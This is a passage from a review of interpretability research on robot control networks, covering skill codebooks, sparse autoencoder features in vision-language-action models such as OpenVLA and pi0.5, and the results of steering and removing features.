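Kobayashi and colleagues built their tasks out of subgoals, so they knew the correct answer, but many real recordings have no such answer. The tasks were also much simpler than a household robot's, and the researchers say larger models and tasks still need testing.

The codes are continuous, so the method does not produce a finite list of skills. An observer would have to collect codes from many runs, group similar ones, name the groups and test the names by running the codes. The number of groups would depend partly on the observer.

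Steering a network is also different from explaining how it normally works. The controllers show that the imitation network can pursue a subgoal when they change its activations, but not that it switches between the same subgoals at the same moments when it runs without the metacontroller.

### Features in vision-language-action models

Researchers have looked for similar structure in vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Because nobody knows in advance which skills these models have learned, many studies use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a small subset of a long list of patterns, called features. Dozens of features may be active at once, whereas a skill codebook usually has one active code at a time.

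In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) studied two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0.5. They sorted the sparse autoencoder features into general ones, which respond to the same event in many recordings, and memorised ones, which respond to particular recordings or scenes. To do this, they labelled 30 features from each of two datasets by hand and trained a classifier on each set.

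Most of the features this method found were not reusable skills. When π0.5 was trained on the simulated LIBERO tasks, the classifier labelled 32 features in one layer as general and 2,012 as memorised. When π0.5 was trained on DROID, a more varied set of real recordings, the classifier labelled 104 features in the same layer as general and 1,942 as memorised.

A few of the general features resembled skills. One was active when the gripper was above an object, just before a grasp. When the researchers strengthened it throughout an episode, the robot approached the object and hovered above it without picking it up. Another was active while the robot carried an object. Strengthening this feature made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, so "go to the destination" may be a better name for it than "carry".

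Each of these tests covered three tasks, and the paper describes the results without giving success rates. Swann and colleagues also report that many features with clear activity patterns had little or unpredictable effect when used for steering. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, a 2026 paper, avoids part of the naming problem by choosing the features in advance, so the results can be compared with a known answer.

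Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, removed features instead of strengthening them. They used the path of the robot's hand to find events such as grasping and releasing, then picked the features whose activity changed most consistently around those events. The table shows average success rates in percent on LIBERO after they removed one feature at a time.

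| Part of the model | Nothing removed | Event-related feature removed | Random feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0 | 48.8 | 68.7 |
| π0.5, vision-language part, layer 5 | 96.8 | 96.0 | 96.3 |
| π0.5, action part, layer 5 | 96.4 | 0.8 | 73.0 |

In OpenVLA, the event-related features clearly mattered more than random ones. But when Jin and colleagues removed a feature linked to one task, success on other tasks fell nearly as much. The same was true in the action part of π0.5. These features seem to support movement in general, so a large drop in success after removing one doesn't show that it is a "grasping skill".

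Some features had a more specific effect. Strengthening one feature in the action part of π0.5 made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average while still completing the task in all 30 trials. The researchers had picked that feature at random, so they would not have found it using their ranking.

In the vision-language part of π0.5, strengthening a feature redirected the robot, but removing one did almost nothing. These results from the two studies seem to conflict, but they are compatible if several features carry similar information. Removing one feature leaves the others in place, as with the deletions from MPQ's library. Strengthening one can still push the robot in a new direction.

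VLAs also show why decoding and control need separate tests. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained linear probes that identified the type of instruction a VLA had received, such as a normal instruction or one telling it not to do a task, with over 99% accuracy. Yet when π0.5 was told not to do a task, it did so anyway in 29 of 30 runs. The instruction still mattered when the scene allowed several goals. On one set of such tasks, leaving the instruction blank lowered success from 92.6% to 5.8%.

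Grant and colleagues also recorded π0.5's activations during one task and copied them into its action part during another. In simulation, the robot's movements then resembled the first task's more than the second's 99.6% of the time. In tests on a real arm, they moved the object from the first task 10–15 cm before copying the activations. The arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials.

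Without the copied activations, the arm went to the object's new position, so the policy could normally adjust to what it saw. The recorded activations seem to have included the object's location as well as the task. Copying them could make the robot repeat a movement, but did not give it a skill for picking up the object wherever it was.
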